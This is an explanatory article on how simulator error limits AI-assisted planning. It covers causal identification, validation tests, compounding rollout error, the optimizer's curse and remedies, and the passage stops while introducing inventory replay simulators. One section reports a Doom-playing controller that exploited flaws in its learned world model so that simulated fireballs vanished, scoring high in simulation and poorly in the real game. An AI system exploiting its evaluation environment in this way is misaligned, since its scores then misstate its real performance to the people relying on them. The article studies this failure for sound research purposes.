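# Simulation fidelity and AI-assisted planning: how model error limits control over economies and societies

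## What planning with a simulation involves, and where errors enter

Planning with a simulation means trying out decisions on a computer model before making one in the world. Transport departments, central banks, health ministries and companies all do it, mostly because they get only one attempt. A government that locks down a country in March cannot rerun the spring without the lockdown. The model, or *simulator*, is a program that takes a state of the world and an action and produces a later state. A *plan* is a set of actions, or a rule for choosing them, and the *planner* is the person, algorithm or AI system that compares plans in the simulator and picks one. An AI planner can compare far more plans than a committee can, but its information about them comes from the simulator. Its choices therefore depend on the simulator's *fidelity*, which is how closely the simulator matches the real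 system on the quantities that matter to the decision.

### The planning loop

Suppose a town's transport office wants more people to ride its buses. The fare is 4, and the office is considering two policies for next year, cutting it to 3 or raising it to 5. Nobody has ruled out a rise, because it would bring in money and earlier rises did not seem to deter anyone.

The office first estimates the present state, including how many people ride, which routes they take and how many of them own cars. It gives the simulator that state and the first plan, and the simulator predicts the state one month later. The office feeds each prediction back in until it reaches the end of the year. One such simulated future is a *rollout*. If the simulator contains an element of chance, the office runs many rollouts and averages them. It does the same for the second plan, scores both plans on the number of riders,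 and picks the one with the higher score. It then changes the fare and counts the actual passengers. It uses the count to correct its estimate of the present state, and perhaps the simulator too, before starting the loop again.

The last step is weak because the office sees only what happened under the fare it chose, not what would have happened under the other. After ten rounds, it may have a long record of good predictions and still know little about the comparison between fares that it has to make every year.

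### Forecasts and interventions

A forecast is an answer to "what will happen?" A projection under an intervention is an answer to "what would happen if we did this?" Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two policymakers who are thinking about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only a good prediction of rain, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes it. In their notation a payoff π depends on a decision X₀ and an outcome Y, and the value of changing the decision slightly is

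dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on Y, just as an umbrella is useful only if it rains. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is how much the decision changes the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella, but the value of a rain dance depends entirely on it. The bus office faces both kinds of problem. Hiring enough drivers for next year's passengers is an umbrella problem, because the office needs to predict how many people will ride. Setting the fare is mostly a rain dance problem, because the office needs to know how the fare will change that number.

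Historical data can hide the difference completely. Say the town's fare went from 2 to 3 to 4 over three years, while yearly ridership went from 100 to 110 to 120 thousand. The line riders = 80 + 10 × fare fits all three points exactly, which would suggest that each fare rise brought in 10 thousand riders. But the office raised the fare only when demand was growing. Each time, growth added 20 thousand riders and the fare rise drove 10 thousand away. Because fare and growth always moved together, the data show only their combined effect, and any pair of effects that adds up to 10 thousand fits exactly. In the table below, ridership is in thousands, and the last two columns assume that growth stops next year.

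| Yearly growth in the model | Effect of raising the fare by 1 | Fit to the three years | Next year with fare 3 | Next year with fare 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +10 | exact | 110 | 130 |
| +10 | 0 | exact | 120 | 120 |
| +20 | −10 (the truth) | exact | 130 | 110 |

An office using the first model raises the fare, expecting 130 thousand riders, but gets only 110 thousand. The fare cut it rejected would have brought 130 thousand, so the model ranked the two plans in the wrong order.

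Testing the models on held-out data would not have caught this. If demand grows for another year and the office raises the fare to 5 as usual, 130 thousand people ride, as all three models predict. More years of the same fare policy would produce the same agreement between the models and the data.

Athey (2019) gives a real example of this problem in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*. Hotels raise prices as they fill up, so in an ordinary data set high prices go with high occupancy. A chain can use that correlation to estimate how full its competitors are, but not to predict what would happen if it raised all its own prices by 5 percent. The correlation would imply that higher prices fill rooms faster, which nobody would believe. Economists call an effect *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would eventually reveal it, and the effect of raising prices is not identified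 here. Athey adds that a model with the true effect can even look worse on test data. In the bus town, a model that used only the fare, with its true effect of −10, would start at 100 and then predict 90 and 80. It would score worse on any measure of fit than the model that has the sign wrong.

A price change that has nothing to do with demand settles the matter. Athey suggests using randomised price experiments, or shifts in a firm's costs that change its prices for reasons unrelated to its customers. But such cost shifts are rare and hard to identify in services and finance, according to *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, a study of hotel pricing.

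*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal definition of an intervention from Judea Pearl's work on causality. A causal model has an equation for each variable, and intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant while leaving every other equation unchanged. In the bus town's past, the equation for the fare was roughly "the fare goes up when demand grows". The plan "set the fare at 5" removes that equation, so data from the years when it held are a poor guide to the plan's effects.

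Dyer and colleagues applied the idea to surrogates, which are fast stand-ins for slow simulators. In their example, an epidemic spreads between neighbouring people on a grid, and a crude lockdown sets the chance of infection to zero. Surrogates trained only on ordinary runs could mispredict the effects of interventions and lead policymakers to worse choices, while those also trained on runs with interventions stayed close to the original simulator. The researchers score a surrogate by its average distance from the original simulator across the interventions a policymaker cares about. The same measure would be sensible for comparing a simulator with a real society, but it can't be computed because nobody can run the society under every plan.

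### Where errors enter

The office may be wrong about the *starting state*. According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling*, the British guidance on modelling travel demand, passengers who travel free account for up to a third of off-peak bus trips, and a fare change does not affect them. If the office assumes that all 120 thousand riders pay, it will overestimate the effect of either plan, even with a perfect model of how paying riders behave.

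*Parameter error* is a wrong number in a model whose equations are right. The office's model might include both growth and fares but put the loss from a fare rise at 5 thousand instead of 10 thousand.

*Structural error* is a missing or wrong mechanism. The fare-only line has one because it leaves out growth. Such an error can be hard to notice because, as Athey notes, the influence of whatever a model omits is attributed to the variables it includes. The office sees a fare coefficient of +10 and nothing to indicate that growth is missing. How much a missing mechanism matters depends on the plan. *Sic Semper Simulation* (Page, Thompson and Koehler, 2021) cites a case from computer networks in which some common simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly when traffic is light, but lead to overestimates of the network's performance by as much as 50 percent when it is heavier.

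There are limits to how far adding detail can reduce a simulation's errors. Page and colleagues illustrate this with the proverb of the kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail. In their version, a modeller adds the nail and then loses the kingdom for want of oats. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) show in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that with 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, the odds are about even that at least one will land more than three standard deviations from its expected value. They acknowledge that leaving inputs out does not help either, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone models it. They also observe that most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data, which tests for parameter error but not structural error. They conclude that such models can explain mechanisms but cannot justifiably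 prescribe what a society should do. A planner who accepts that conclusion would have to drop the step of the planning loop that selects the highest-scoring option.

*Scenario error* is a wrong assumption about outside conditions, such as the "no growth" in the table. The usual precaution is to run the same model under different sets of assumptions, as the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M4 Forecasting and Uncertainty* describes for transport projects. Even a large scenario error doesn't change which plan is better if it affects both equally. If the town grows by 20 thousand riders after all, both plans gain 20 thousand and their order stays the same. A simulator can therefore forecast badly and still be good enough for choosing between plans. Page and colleagues attribute the success of a model of the US border with Mexico partly to a narrow question of this kind. The model compared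 the end results of different mixes of patrol agents and surveillance technology.

The remaining source of error is *people changing their behaviour in response to the plan*. At the same border, more arrests in one sector lead migrants to cross in the next one. A simulator that holds their routes fixed has a structural error that is unusually hard to find in advance, because the response begins only when the plan does. Macroeconomists have argued over this problem for decades. Each step of a rollout starts from the output of the previous step, so an error from any of these sources can grow as the rollout gets longer.

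### Verification, calibration and validation

*Verification* means checking that the code does what its programmers intended. The fare-only model passes because the program multiplies the fare by 10 and adds 80, as it should. *Calibration* means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches data, and the fare-only model matches its data exactly. (The Department for Transport reserves the word for adjustment, often by trial and error, and uses "estimation" when a statistical procedure sets the parameters.) For *agent-based models*, which compute social outcomes from many interacting individuals, households or firms, calibration can take up much of the available computing time. O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* that experiments on such a model start from a match with observed data, and that computing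 limits often make it hard to reach that match in time for a decision.

The fare-only model should fail at *validation*, which means testing a model, for a stated use, against evidence that was not used to build it. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) says that a model used to answer several questions must be judged separately for each, and that it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Modellers should decide how accurate the model needs to be before they start building it, or soon after. A model that succeeds under many conditions may still fail elsewhere in the range where they intend to use it.

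Who makes the judgement also matters. It is often the development team, but Sargent would usually prefer the model's users or an independent third party. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British Government Analysis Function's guidance on analysis, requires that someone other than the analyst check the analysis. It distinguishes verification from validation in much the same way, with verification against the specification and validation against the users' needs.

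### Validation tests, from weakest to strongest

An **expert plausibility** check asks people who know the real system whether the model's assumptions and outputs make sense. It is an easy way to catch absurd results, such as a bus model in which higher fares attract passengers. It does little to establish how large an effect is, and the verdict depends on which experts are asked. If the model is a machine-learning system whose workings nobody can readily follow, the experts can judge only its outputs. *PolicySimEval* (2025), a proposed benchmark for policy simulations, adds that manual review of agent-based models takes a lot of labour and is hard to reproduce.

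**Reproducing known patterns.** The modeller checks whether the simulator generates the traffic flows or price cycles that people have already observed. A simulator that fails this check is unlikely to predict changes in those patterns well. Passing is only weak evidence that it will, because many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, as all three models in the table do. The Department for Transport warns modellers that a model may reproduce the base year's travel satisfactorily and still predict badly how people respond to a change in costs.

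**Predicting held-out data.** The modeller hides part of the record, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden part. This catches overfitting, in which a flexible model has fitted the noise in its data. It cannot separate causes that moved together in both parts of the record. A model can also predict well without having learned the mechanism. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes an AI model that was trained on planetary orbits and predicted held-out orbits almost perfectly. When it was fine-tuned to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different law for different slices of the data. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), compares this gap to the one between Kepler, who fitted curves to the orbits, and Newton, who found the forces behind them, and notes that a training set of 20 billion tokens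 did not close it. Such a model could be trusted to predict the position of Mars next year, but it would not help anyone planning to change Mars's orbit.

**Predicting the effect of an intervention.** Here the modeller compares the simulator's response to a change with a response that somebody has measured. British transport modellers do a modest version of this, which they call realism testing. They raise a cost by 10 or 20 percent in the model and compute the elasticity, the proportional change in travel for a given proportional change in cost:

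e = (log V₁ − log V₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

where V is travel and C is cost, before (0) and after (1) the change. For bus passengers who pay full fare, the Department for Transport expects a value between −0.35 and −0.9. Raising the town's fare from 4 to 4.4 gives +0.34 in the first model of the table, zero in the second and −0.36 in the third. Only the true one passes, and it passes narrowly.

The expected range comes from the May 2024 version of the guidance, which the Department for Transport updated in December 2025, and is based on a statistical synthesis of 2,023 price elasticities from 204 British studies. The range is wide enough that, for the same small fare rise, a model at one end predicts a loss of about 4 thousand of the town's riders and a model at the other end about 10 thousand. The department tells modellers whose results fall outside the range to adjust their parameters until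 they get an acceptable response. That is reasonable advice, but once they have followed it, the test is part of calibration and no longer counts as independent evidence. RAND's *Bus fare and journey time elasticities and diversion factors for transport*, a review of the research, found very little new evidence on bus fares and called for more estimates from real changes to transport.

A stricter version makes the prediction before the intervention happens. In Access Magazine (2002), the economist Daniel McFadden describes doing this for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The standard tool at the time, the gravity model, made the traffic between two zones proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. It could track existing flows but was little use for predicting demand for a kind of transport that did not exist yet.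 McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled how each chose among ways to get to work, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent. When the team interviewed the same people again in 1975, BART's share was 6.2 percent.

McFadden concluded that the forecasts were partly right for the wrong reasons. The model overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep using buses once BART was running. It predicted that 14.9 percent of work trips would be by bus and 55.8 percent by driving alone, but the actual shares were 12.2 and 59.9 percent. A planner could have used the model to decide how many trains to run, but would have built too few parking spaces at the stations by relying on it. A successful prediction of one intervention is strong evidence about the quantity it got right, but errors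 that cancelled out this time may not cancel under the next plan.

In a **field trial**, the planner carries out the plan for real on a small scale. The bus office could pick half its routes at random, charge 5 on those and keep 4 on the rest. Growth affects both halves alike, so the office can measure the fare's effect from the difference in ridership, without a model of growth. The result holds only for the length and scale of the trial. The Department for Transport estimates, mostly from rail data, that travellers on trips of under 20 miles show 59 percent of their long-run response to a price change in the first year and take about six years to show all of it, so a one-year trial would miss about two-fifths of the loss. Some passengers may also walk to a cheaper route, which they couldn't do if every route cost 5. A trial primarily tests the plan, and it tests the simulator only if the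 office wrote down the simulator's prediction beforehand. Some plans, such as a new rail line, can't be tried on a small scale.

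## Planning inside learned simulators: how small errors grow and get exploited

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, or *reward*. Trial and error is slow on a physical robot, and falls can be expensive. Many researchers therefore train a second program, a learned simulator or *world model*, to predict what the robot or game will do next, and let the first program practise on the predictions. Games and robots are good for studying planning errors because researchers can run the chosen plan many times in the real system and compare the results with the simulated score, which governments can't do with an economy.

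### How an error grows during a rollout

Suppose a simulator is off by at most e after one step from the true state. In a rollout, only the first step starts from the true state. The second starts from the simulator's own first output, which is already off by up to e. How that error changes depends on the system's *sensitivity*, L. If two states are a distance d apart and the same action follows in both, they are at most L × d apart one step later. Sensitivity is below 1 for a marble settling in a bowl, since marbles released at different points end up together, and above 1 for a pencil balancing on its tip.

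After two steps the error is therefore at most Le + e, which is the old error multiplied by L plus a new one. After three steps it is at most L²e + Le + e, and after H steps

error ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply eH. The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 1 percent.

| Sensitivity L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
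| 0.9 | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 6% | 57% | 443% |

After five steps the three systems look much the same, so a short test would hardly tell them apart. With L at 0.9, the error can never pass e/(1 − L), or 10 percent, however long the rollout. With L at 1.1, halving the one-step error to 0.5 percent delays the bound from reaching 57 percent by only six steps, from step 20 to step 26. A mistake about the starting state is also multiplied by L at every step. A 1 percent mistake adds almost 7 percentage points by step 20 when L is 1.1, but only about 0.1 when L is 0.9.

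Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of the bound that also covers systems with randomness. In their theorem, L is the smaller of the simulator's sensitivity and the real system's. Using the smaller value helps less than it seems to, because a simulator that damps differences the real system amplifies will make large one-step errors somewhere, unless all the states in question lie close together.

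They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems. Elsewhere it is often loose, because it adds up the one-step errors as if none of them cancel. If the errors are independent and random, with a typical size of 1 percent and L equal to 1, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 20 steps is about 4.5 percent instead of 20. L is also the highest sensitivity over all states, and a walking robot may be that sensitive only while it stands on one foot. Many quantities also have natural limits, so the error in a simulated share of commuters can't exceed 100 percentage points, even when the bound is 443.

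The theorem applies to a fixed sequence of actions. If each action instead depends on the current state, the effective sensitivity can be lower, as when a driver corrects the steering, or higher, as when the driver overcorrects.

### From wrong states to wrong scores

The planner picks plans by their scores, so what matters in the end is the error in a plan's total reward. The standard result about this is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a plan that runs for H steps and earns between 0 and 1 at each. The largest error in a single step's reward is ε_R. The other error, ε_T, is about where the system goes next. To compute it, take the simulator's probability for each possible next state, subtract the true probability, and add up the sizes of the differences.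 If the simulator gives a breakdown 1 percentage point too much and normal running 1 point too little, ε_T is 0.02. Then

|true value − simulated value| ≤ ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4

The first term allows for one reward error at every step. The second is larger because a wrong transition affects every later step. At each step, the simulator sends at most a fraction ε_T/2 of its rollouts to the wrong state. A wrong transition at the first step can make the rewards wrong for all H − 1 remaining steps, one at the second step can do so for H − 2, and so on. These counts add up to H(H − 1)/2, so the error can grow with the square of the planning horizon.

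Suppose a delivery van earns 1 for each day on the road. The real van never breaks down, but the simulator gives it a 1 percent chance each day of breaking down for good. The lemma allows an error in predicted earnings of up to 1.9 for a 20-day plan and 7.8 for a 40-day plan, about four times as much. As a share of the most the van could earn, the error about doubles, from 9.5 to 19.5 percent. This explains why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024), which measures the error against the maximum total reward, calls it linear.

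For a 400-day plan, the lemma allows an error of 798, although the van can't earn more than 400. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the usual proof, which lets the simulator misplace fresh probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. A van that has already broken down in the simulation cannot break down again. Their corrected bound, for a simulator that has the rewards right, is

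H − (2/ε_T) × (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H)

The bound is 1.8 for 20 days, 6.9 for 40 days, and 302 for 400 days. The van's error equals this bound, so nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the system.

The lemma bounds the gap between one plan's simulated value and its true value. A planner who picks the highest-scoring plan can lose up to twice that bound, because the simulated value may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) arrives at the same factor of two and splits the error into two parts. In the bus town, the office might misjudge how its present riders react to a fare, which is a *response error*. Or it might predict the reaction correctly but apply it to the wrong mix of riders because of errors in earlier months of the rollout. This is a *state-displacement error*, which can occur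 only in a rollout of more than one step.

Learned simulators have a worse reputation for compounding error than the lemma suggests they should. Jiang suspects that this comes from how researchers train them. The lemma requires the simulator's probabilities to be nearly right, but many simulators output a single next state and are trained to bring it close to the true one. A prediction that places a ball one millimetre from its real position is very close in distance but completely wrong by the lemma's measure, because all the probability is on a state that did not occur. Such a small error is harmless if nearby positions are worth about the same to the planner, but it can do a lot of harm if the predicted state is one that the real system can never reach, as happens with simulators that predict raw pixels.

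Testing the simulator only on the rewards it predicts can be misleading too. Jiang constructs a game in which the first move leads at random to one of two rooms. Going left earns 1 in one room and going right earns 1 in the other, so a player who checks which room they are in always earns 1. A false simulator has a single room where either move earns ½. When the test is predicting rewards from the recorded moves alone, the false simulator scores better. Its average squared error is ¼, while the true simulator's is ½ because it picks a room at random, which may not match the recorded one. Yet the false simulator predicts only ½ for the best plan, which really earns 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that improvements have to come from changing what simulators are trained to get right, since the lemma's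 dependence on the horizon is tight.

### Comparing many plans

The errors so far have concerned one plan at a time, but a planner compares many. An error that affects every plan equally, like the wrong growth assumption in the bus town, does not change their ranking. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, whose 2006 paper named the problem described next, give the example of different ways to develop an oil field, all scored with the same estimate of the oil in the ground. A shared error still matters if the planner compares the top-ranked plan with something outside the simulator, such as a fixed budget.

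Errors specific to one plan don't cancel, and picking the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the plan with the highest error wins, and its score is on average 0.85 too high. This average overestimate rises to about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000.

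Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when scores are unbiased, the winning plan's score is on average at least as high as its true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher than that plan's. The score minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the truly best plan, where it averages zero because the scores are unbiased.

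When a simulator's errors are normally distributed, the optimizer's curse grows slowly as the search widens. If an AI planner compares 10,000 plans instead of 10, its chosen plan will fall short of the prediction by about two and a half times as much on average. The wider search may well still be worthwhile if the plans differ enough in actual value. It is riskier with a simulator that is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by a huge amount, because a wide search is likely to come across those errors.

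The planner overrates its chosen plan most when all the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three plans with different true values. When neighbouring plans differ by one standard deviation of the error, the planner picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they differ by three standard deviations, it picks the best one 98 percent of the time and the average overrating falls to 0.07.

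The curse is also weaker when the errors are correlated. Suppose the simulator overrates or underrates each of two equally good plans by 1, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one plan is overrated three times out of four, and the winning plan's score is 0.5 too high on average. If both plans always have the same error, the winning plan's score is correct on average.

The standard correction is *shrinkage*, which means pulling each score towards the average for plans of its kind:

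adjusted score = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

Here m is the average true value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's error. With 100 plans, m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the winner will score about 3.5 on average. The formula halves this to about 1.8, the average true value of such a winner.

If σ is the same for every plan, shrinkage lowers the planner's expectations but doesn't change the choice. The choice can change when σ is larger for some plans than for others. Say a familiar plan scores 3 with σ = 0.5, and a novel one scores 4 with σ = 2. With m and τ as before, the familiar plan's adjusted score is 2.4 and the novel plan's is 0.8, so the planner should take the familiar one.

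Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply m and τ. If there are many comparable plans, their scores can help estimate both. In the example with 100 plans, the scores have a variance of about 2, and subtracting the error's variance of 1 leaves a variance of about 1 for the true values. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is based on this idea. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the problem, notes that the analysis appears in Smith and Winkler's paper and in another from about the same time. This approach is of little use for a plan unlike any other.

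Ben-Haim proposes an alternative that doesn't need m or τ. The planner sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan that could withstand the largest error and still reach it. With a minimum of 1, the familiar plan has a margin of 2, which is four times its error of 0.5, while the novel plan's margin of 3 is only one and a half times its error. The method still needs an error size for each plan, which a simulator with a missing mechanism may not reveal.

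### An agent that exploited its simulated game

*Model exploitation* is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the search actively steers towards the simulator's mistakes. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player tries to stay alive. An attempt lasts at most 2,100 time steps, and the task counts as solved if the player survives for an average of 750.

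Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts at a video game by a player that moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together the two networks formed a simulated game, and the researchers trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside it.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could read the simulator's internal state, which a normal player never sees, and this made such tricks easier to find.

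The researchers addressed this by making the simulated game more random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random each prediction is. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures, then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the simulator | Average steps survived in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
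| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with the best simulated score did slightly worse in the real game than a player that moves at random, which survives for 210 steps. Exploitation explains only part of this result. The simulator also had a structural error at a temperature of 0.1: the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost every plan got a near-perfect score. At 1.15, a fireball trick was less likely to work twice in a row, and the controller had to learn to dodge.

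At a temperature of 1.30, the extra randomness made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned a more cautious and less successful way of playing. Nobody could have identified 1.15 as the best setting from the simulated scores, because they fell steadily as the temperature rose. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by playing the real game, but a planner who gets only one attempt would have to guess which setting to use.

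They blame the exploit on states far from the training data, where the simulator was wrong. Random players rarely get into the situations that a skilled player seeks out. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulators that language models write as program code. Developers accept such a program once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. The sample almost never includes the deep, rare positions that a competent player reaches, so a program can pass with a perfect score and still be wrong about the positions that decide the game. Ordinary held-out testing is therefore even weaker for a planner, because the held-out data come from the old behavior that the planner is meant to replace.

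### Remedies and what they cost

Short rollouts limit how far an error can grow. With a one-step error of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 1.1, stopping after 10 steps instead of 20 reduces the bound from 57 to 16 percent. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* cites the quadratic growth of error as the reason researchers such as Janner and colleagues (2019) kept their rollouts to fewer than about 10 steps. They started each rollout from a state the real system had visited. According to the 2026 survey *World Models* (not Ha and Schmidhuber's paper of the same name), this approach kept errors from accumulating and still greatly reduced the number of trials on the real system.

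However, a short rollout leaves out everything that happens after it ends. Reinforcement learning therefore adds a separate estimate of the final state's long-run value, learned from experience. A robot can gather that experience by walking for another day, but a government raising its pension age would have to wait for the affected workers to retire.

**Replanning** means carrying out only the first action of a plan, observing the result, and planning again from there. If each observation reveals the true state, the error resets to zero. With the same numbers as above, a full correction every five steps keeps the error below about 6 percent for as long as the plan runs.

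*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) tested whether simulated rollouts ranked 24 sensing conditions for a robot in the same order as the robot's actual deviation from its path when it steered with feedback. The rollouts ran for 5, 20 or 80 steps, with landmark corrections every step, every 5 steps, every 20 steps or never. Agreement between the rankings fell most when long rollouts had rare corrections or none, but a long horizon alone did not spoil it.

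This is fairly good news for planners who receive frequent data and can change course. But replanning can't undo the first action, which may be a decision to build a railway. It also requires a new search at every step, which causes delay on a robot.

**Ensembles** are groups of separately trained simulators, usually trained on the same data. If their errors were independent, averaging five simulators would cut the typical error by more than half. The planner can also treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data are thin. But simulators trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. In the bus town, adding more models that leave out growth would not correct the prediction that higher fares attract riders.

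A planner can subtract a penalty from a plan's score wherever the simulators disagree. Such **uncertainty penalties** are common when a program has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. They discourage the planner from exploiting the simulators' errors by making unfamiliar states less attractive, but this also discourages anything new. A planner with a strong enough penalty would have rejected BART, since nobody had data on how Bay Area commuters would use it. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem. One reason, which the bus models show, is that a penalty based on disagreement is zero when all the simulators are wrong in the same way.

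Researchers disagree about whether caution is the right default. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for long rollouts without a built-in preference for familiar states. It uses 100 simulators where Janner and colleagues used 5, arguing that a small group represents the uncertainty poorly once errors have compounded. It also applies layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a neural network. This limits how much the predicted state can change in one step, so the rollout's distance from its starting point can grow at most linearly with its length, instead of exponentially. The method requires training twenty times as many simulators, although they can run in parallel. Limiting drift also prevents only absurd predictions, and the remaining ones can still be wrong.

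### Long rollouts in current systems

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, try to avoid feeding errors back into the simulator. Their simulator takes the present state and a whole sequence of planned actions, and predicts all the resulting states at once. No prediction becomes the input to the next, so the recursion behind the error-growth bound does not arise. The robot still carries out only the first action before it chooses again. On the tasks they show from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid robot tasks, the method had the best average performance of those they compared. They also used it to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs. These results show how well the robot performs, but they don't establish how accurate the predicted states are, and predictions for later steps can still be wrong.

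*SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on a world model for quadrotor drones, measures the growth of error more directly. It uses a *compounding ratio*, which is the error of a rollout that runs on its own outputs divided by the error of predictions that receive the true state at each step. A ratio above 1 means that feeding back the outputs has added error. The paper's simulator predicts a compressed description of the drone's state, and over long rollouts its ratio was lower than the comparison model's. Over the first few steps the ratio could fall below 1, so a short test would have revealed little about the long-run trend. A simulator with a large one-step error can also have a low ratio, so a low ratio doesn't by itself show that a simulator is accurate.

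Compounding error remains unsolved in 2026. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. The problem is especially bad when a robot touches things, because two nearly identical states can lead to very different ones, as when a foot lands on a stair or just misses it. No finite L in the bound covers that moment. The roadmap recommends building simulators whose errors stay within limits over the horizon the planner needs, instead of aiming only for a lower one-step error.

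### Decisions that depend on how people respond

People may change their behaviour when an AI system starts making decisions about them. *Hierarchical World Models for Strategic AI Agents* defines the *strategic simulation gap* as the difference between how well an AI agent's long-range decisions turn out in simulation and in use, when human behaviour is uncertain. Its main theorem gives a lower bound on this gap. The bound depends on how much people change their behaviour once the AI system is in operation, so a better simulation of their earlier behaviour can't remove it. Suppose a company uses AI to predict which customers will escalate a complaint, and serves those customers first. If customers notice, more of them may threaten to escalate.

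The proposed system has separate levels for physical events, human responses and strategic outcomes. Its training mixes simulated and real data in proportions that depend on how easy outcomes are to check in each field. It was more accurate than the best alternative by 4.3 percentage points in assigning software bugs, 8.7 in predicting escalated complaints and 8.3 in medical triage. It also needed about half as much data.

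These gains are useful, but they are measured against other methods, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap between simulation and use remains. The improvements were larger in the two fields where outcomes are harder to check, which is encouraging, although the accuracy figures there are probably less certain. All three tasks consist of many separate cases inside an organisation, most of which are soon settled, whereas a tax reform has one outcome, years later, and gives far more people a reason to adapt to it.

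*Augur* (2026), a system for rehearsing public reactions to product and policy decisions, tests whether adding a simulation improves forecasts at all. Language models forecast the outcomes of 50 past decisions from either the title of the decision alone or the title together with a simulation of how various people would react over time. The simulation did not meet the standard for success set in advance, which was an average gain of 6 percentage points and, for most of the models, more wrong forecasts corrected than right ones made wrong. It helped most when a model could infer little from the title, and was redundant when the title gave the answer away. This pattern is a weaker finding because the standard applied only to the overall result. It is still plausible, since a simulation run by a language model can add little to what the same model already knows about a familiar decision.

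## Stock planning in one company, and whether it scales to an economy

Every week Amazon decides how many units of each product to order from its suppliers. Ordering too few loses sales, and ordering too many leaves goods sitting in a warehouse. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to train a neural network to make these decisions, then tested it in a randomised trial. This problem is unusually well suited to simulation because almost all the simulator's inputs can be taken from historical data.

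### Replaying the records with a different order

For each week of a rollout, the simulator takes a product's demand, selling price and purchase cost from the company's records. It computes only the stock:

stock at the end of the week = stock at the start + deliveries − demand (or zero, if demand is larger)

Such a program is a *replay simulator*. Suppose a shop buys a product for 6 and sells it for 10, and an order takes a week to arrive. The shop started with 10 units. Eight customers wanted one in the first week and 12 in the second. The shop actually ordered 5 units in week 1, so it had 7 for week 2, and 5 customers left with nothing. The planner can replay the same two weeks with different order quantities.

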